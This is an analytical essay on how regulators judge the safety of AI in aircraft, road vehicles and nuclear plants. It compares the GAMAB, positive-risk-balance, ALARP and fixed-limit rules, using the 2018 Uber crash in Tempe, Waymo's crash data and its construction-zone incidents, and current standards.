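Suppose that tests of a camera-based landing system support a claim of at most one dangerous error per 1,000 landings, and the target is one in a billion. Other safeguards would have to catch all but one in a million of those errors. A radio landing aid might provide most of that protection, and a pilot who can see the runway might provide some. At an airfield with no landing aid, in an aircraft with no pilot, the only safeguard left is the geometric check, which can't detect a wrong answer that is geometrically possible. Better verification of the network would strengthen the claim of one in 1,000, but no current method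 could support a claim a million times stricter.

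## Whether being no worse than the existing system is enough

If nobody can show that a learned landing system meets its one-in-a-billion target, its developer might instead claim that aircraft with the system are no more dangerous than those already flying. Whether that is enough depends partly on how safe the old system was. If it was unsafe, regulators who only compare the two can end up approving a new system that is just as dangerous. Holding the new system to a fixed limit avoids this, but regulators can then reject an improvement because it still misses the limit, which leaves the more dangerous system in use.

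### Four rules for one taxi fleet

French railways use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". The rule, described in the European railway standard EN 50126, requires a new rail system to carry no more risk overall than any equivalent existing system. Engineers may accept more risk from one hazard, such as closing doors, if they reduce the risk from others by at least as much. GAMAB is therefore closer to dominance in probability than to dominance situation by situation.

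*Positive risk balance* is a similar rule for automated driving, but unlike GAMAB, it requires an improvement on the existing system. In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wrote that authorities should license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. It added that the risks engineers cannot remove are no reason to refuse a license to vehicles that meet this condition.

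EN 50126 also describes an absolute target, *minimum endogenous mortality*, which doesn't depend on how safe existing railways are. Under this target, a new technical system may add at most 1 death per 100,000 people a year, a twentieth of the lowest death rate of any age group (about 2 per 10,000 people a year).

British law instead requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* that a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

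Suppose human taxi drivers cause 10 deaths a year in a city, and an automated fleet driving the same miles would cause 8. GAMAB and positive risk balance both allow the fleet. A fixed limit of 5 deaths forbids it, so the human drivers go on causing 10. Under ALARP, the company also has to consider whether it could reduce the risk further. If fitting a second laser to every vehicle would cost £1 million a year and prevent one death, and society values preventing a death at £2 million, the company has to fit the lasers, even though its fleet is already safer than human drivers. If the lasers would cost £50 million a year, the company probably doesn't have to fit them.

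Mascherona and colleagues point out that a company following ALARP can run out of practicable improvements while the risk is still high, so the British nuclear industry also has to meet numerical targets. For a person living near a nuclear site, the regulator's limit for the risk of death from accidents is 1 in 10,000 a year, and its objective is 1 in a million.

### Which drivers to compare with

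A rule that an automated vehicle be no worse than local drivers can be strict in one city and lenient in another. Waymo estimates that, on the kinds of streets where its taxis drive, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. An automated vehicle with a rate of 3 would pass in San Francisco, with 55 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and fail in Phoenix, with 54 percent more. The rule would allow a crash rate in San Francisco more than three times as high as in Phoenix.

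The human crash rate includes crashes by drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make automated vehicles safe. They consider it legitimate to compare automated vehicles both with how people drive on average and with how well a person could drive.

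The choice of which human drivers to compare against can change the result. Suppose impaired or distracted drivers account for 10 percent of miles and half of all crashes. The other drivers then crash at 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56 percent, of the average rate. An automated vehicle that crashes 30 percent less often than the average driver would still crash more often than these other drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the stricter comparison, with "careful and competent" human drivers.

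Comparing automated driving with attentive human driving is harder, because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but says it can't easily produce a crash rate for such drivers. The choice of benchmark probably matters less for Waymo than for a company with a smaller advantage. Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 18 percent of the human average, and attentive drivers would need an even lower rate to do better.

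The baseline also changes over time. As people buy cars with better automatic braking, human drivers have fewer crashes, so an automated vehicle that was once better than average could become worse than average even if its own crash rate stays the same. A regulator has to repeat the comparison to know whether the result still holds.

### What a fixed limit could cost

If a regulator had allowed no more than 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's taxis would have had to stay off the road, because their rate is 0.67. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same 271.3 million miles would have had 841 more injury crashes than its taxis did.

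The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state road-safety offices, makes a similar argument in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' deadly record.

The figure of 841 assumes that every Waymo mile replaces a human-driven mile. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could add traffic, which would reduce the benefit or even reverse it. At the rates Waymo reports, though, its taxis would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

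The National Academies committee says that tolerating too much risk harms safety and tolerating too little harms innovation. It notes that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than air passengers do today. But the brothers were mostly risking their own lives, while a pedestrian who encounters an automated taxi has not agreed to take part in a trial.

Fixed limits sometimes come from comparisons with existing systems. The European Union's 2022 rules for automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles. Showing by testing alone that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, according to the zero-failure bound. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times as far as Waymo has driven.

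### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was a modified Volvo XC90. Volvo sells that model with a system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't react. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that both functions worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's software took control.

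Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction:

| | Uber's software, in the crash | Volvo's system, in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| First warning to the person in the driver's seat | About 0.2 seconds before impact | 2.5 seconds before |
| Automatic emergency braking | None | From 1.4 seconds before |
| Result | Hit the pedestrian at 39 mph | Missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in 3 |

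Uber's software detected the pedestrian well before the crash but recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for a second, as designed. Its designers had also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

In this situation, the car with the AI did worse than the same car would have done without it, even if the driver had done nothing. This is a counterexample to situation-by-situation dominance, though it depends on a simulation by the manufacturer. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so 17 out of 20 may be optimistic. But the factory system could have been much less effective than that and still done better than no emergency braking.

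One crash can't show which car was safer on average. Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. In 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car. That record is weak evidence of how the software would respond to someone crossing away from a crosswalk, a case its designers had not provided for.

Engineers who want an automated car to be at least as safe as the factory car could leave the factory braking on as a guard. Volvo and Uber considered this unworkable because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. An existing safety function therefore may not work as well after engineers add an AI. Even when working normally, Volvo's system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians only at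 speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was doing 45 as it approached the crash site.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available during automated driving. NTSB investigators found that switching these systems off without fully replacing them had increased the risk, and that making them available reduced it.

A fair comparison also has to include the person in the driver's seat. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and had looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The investigators described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention because the automation usually works. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The car with one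 operator should therefore have had to match the safety of both the factory Volvo and Uber's earlier two-operator car.

### Fewer injuries alongside new failures

Waymo's record is much stronger evidence about averages. Besides the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, its latest figures show 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues independently found 81 percent fewer injury crashes in data through 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president calling the cars safer "on a limited scale".

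Part of the difference comes from empty cars. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so there were fewer people to injure. Putting fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

The improvement also took longer to show for some groups. In the independent study, Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.38 to 3.69. In Waymo's newer and larger data set, which counts only crashes with injuries, Waymo had 9 crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had about 65. A regulator that required proof of improvement for every group would have had to wait for the larger data set.

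Even on surface streets, where Waymo's average is good, its vehicles have made repeated mistakes in particular situations. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were driving into flooded streets. A car can pass many stopped school buses before a child steps out, so a problem like this may not appear in the injury figures for some time.

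On freeways, the repeated problem was construction zones. Waymo described the first cases in a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

- On 11 April, one vehicle drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix.
- On 19 April, five more did the same.
- On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

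The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, changed the software so that vehicles would recognise construction zones better and slow down near them, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three Waymo vehicles drove into another construction zone on 5 November, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways. Waymo then also suspended freeway service in other states, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that its taxis are still running on California's surface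 streets.

The 82 percent figure leaves out freeways, so the ban doesn't contradict it. Waymo says its November entries into construction zones involved no injuries or collisions. Even if each of the 16 entries in April, May and November had caused an injury, adding those injuries to the surface-street total would have lowered the reduction only from 82 to about 81 percent. A rule like GAMAB considers the total, so a company could offset the extra risk to construction workers with fewer injuries to everyone else.

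The entries also came in groups, probably because the vehicles run the same software. Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, but if one Waymo mishandles a layout of cones, the next may too. The same crew could then face several vehicles in one night. For the same reason, testers can't treat seven vehicles passing one site as seven independent trials.

None of these accounts includes how often human drivers enter closed construction zones, so it isn't clear that Waymo's vehicles were worse. The DMV didn't rely on that comparison. It called the vehicles an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering these zones after Waymo had tried to correct the problem, and it will keep the ban until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV set this requirement for one hazard on one type of road, without considering whether the whole fleet was safer than human drivers.

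### What regulators and standards ask for

Few of the main documents on AI in aircraft, road vehicles and nuclear plants rely on a comparison with the old system:

| Document | Status | Main evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, aviation | Draft as of October 2026 | A controlled process for developing learned components |
| EASA AI Concept Paper Issue 02, aviation | Guidance, 2024 | A controlled learning process, and a clear division of authority between people and AI |
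| ASTM F3269, aviation | Published 2017, revised 2021 | A trustworthy monitor and backup around an untrusted function |
| UL 4600, road vehicles | Published 2020, since revised | A safety case, with measurements that show when it stops being true |
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Published 2024 | An argument, with evidence, that the AI is acceptably safe in the vehicle |
| Report for the UK nuclear regulator | Final version, March 2026 | Analysis of the whole system before the AI component |

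Aviation combines an absolute target with evidence about how engineers developed the system. ED-324/ARP6983 will set out a development process for machine-learning components, but Tan describes it as still a draft. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

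Tan also mentions the *Overarching Properties*, an approach that came from work sponsored by the US aviation regulator but isn't official guidance. A developer would have to show that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the product behaves as intended, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. The last property is especially hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can list everything it has learned.

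ASTM F3269 comes closest to the containment approach, since it covers runtime assurance. But a system that meets it isn't necessarily as safe as the one it replaces. In the Tempe crash, a runtime guard could have limited Uber's software in many ways and still given less protection than the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking.

Road-vehicle standards rely mainly on argument. Valiaveedu (2026) explains in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* that UL 4600 combines a safety case with *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show when a vehicle in service departs from the case's claims. For Waymo, one indicator could be the number of construction-zone entries per million freeway miles. UL 4600 doesn't set a required level of safety, so a developer can choose a comparison with human drivers, a fixed limit or both, but must defend the choice.

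Governments add their own requirements. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes new rules that increase the DMV's oversight and let companies with permits run heavy automated trucks.

The UK nuclear regulator commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report that recommends an approach but doesn't set rules. Adelard advises engineers to analyse the whole system, including its operators, before concentrating on the AI, which is hard to specify and test. Adelard also considers assuring an AI that keeps learning while in use infeasible in most cases, because engineers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe.

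Matching the old system's risk isn't enough for British nuclear plants. If an operator replaced a control system with an equally risky AI, the law would still require any further safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. One such safeguard might be keeping the old system as a backup.
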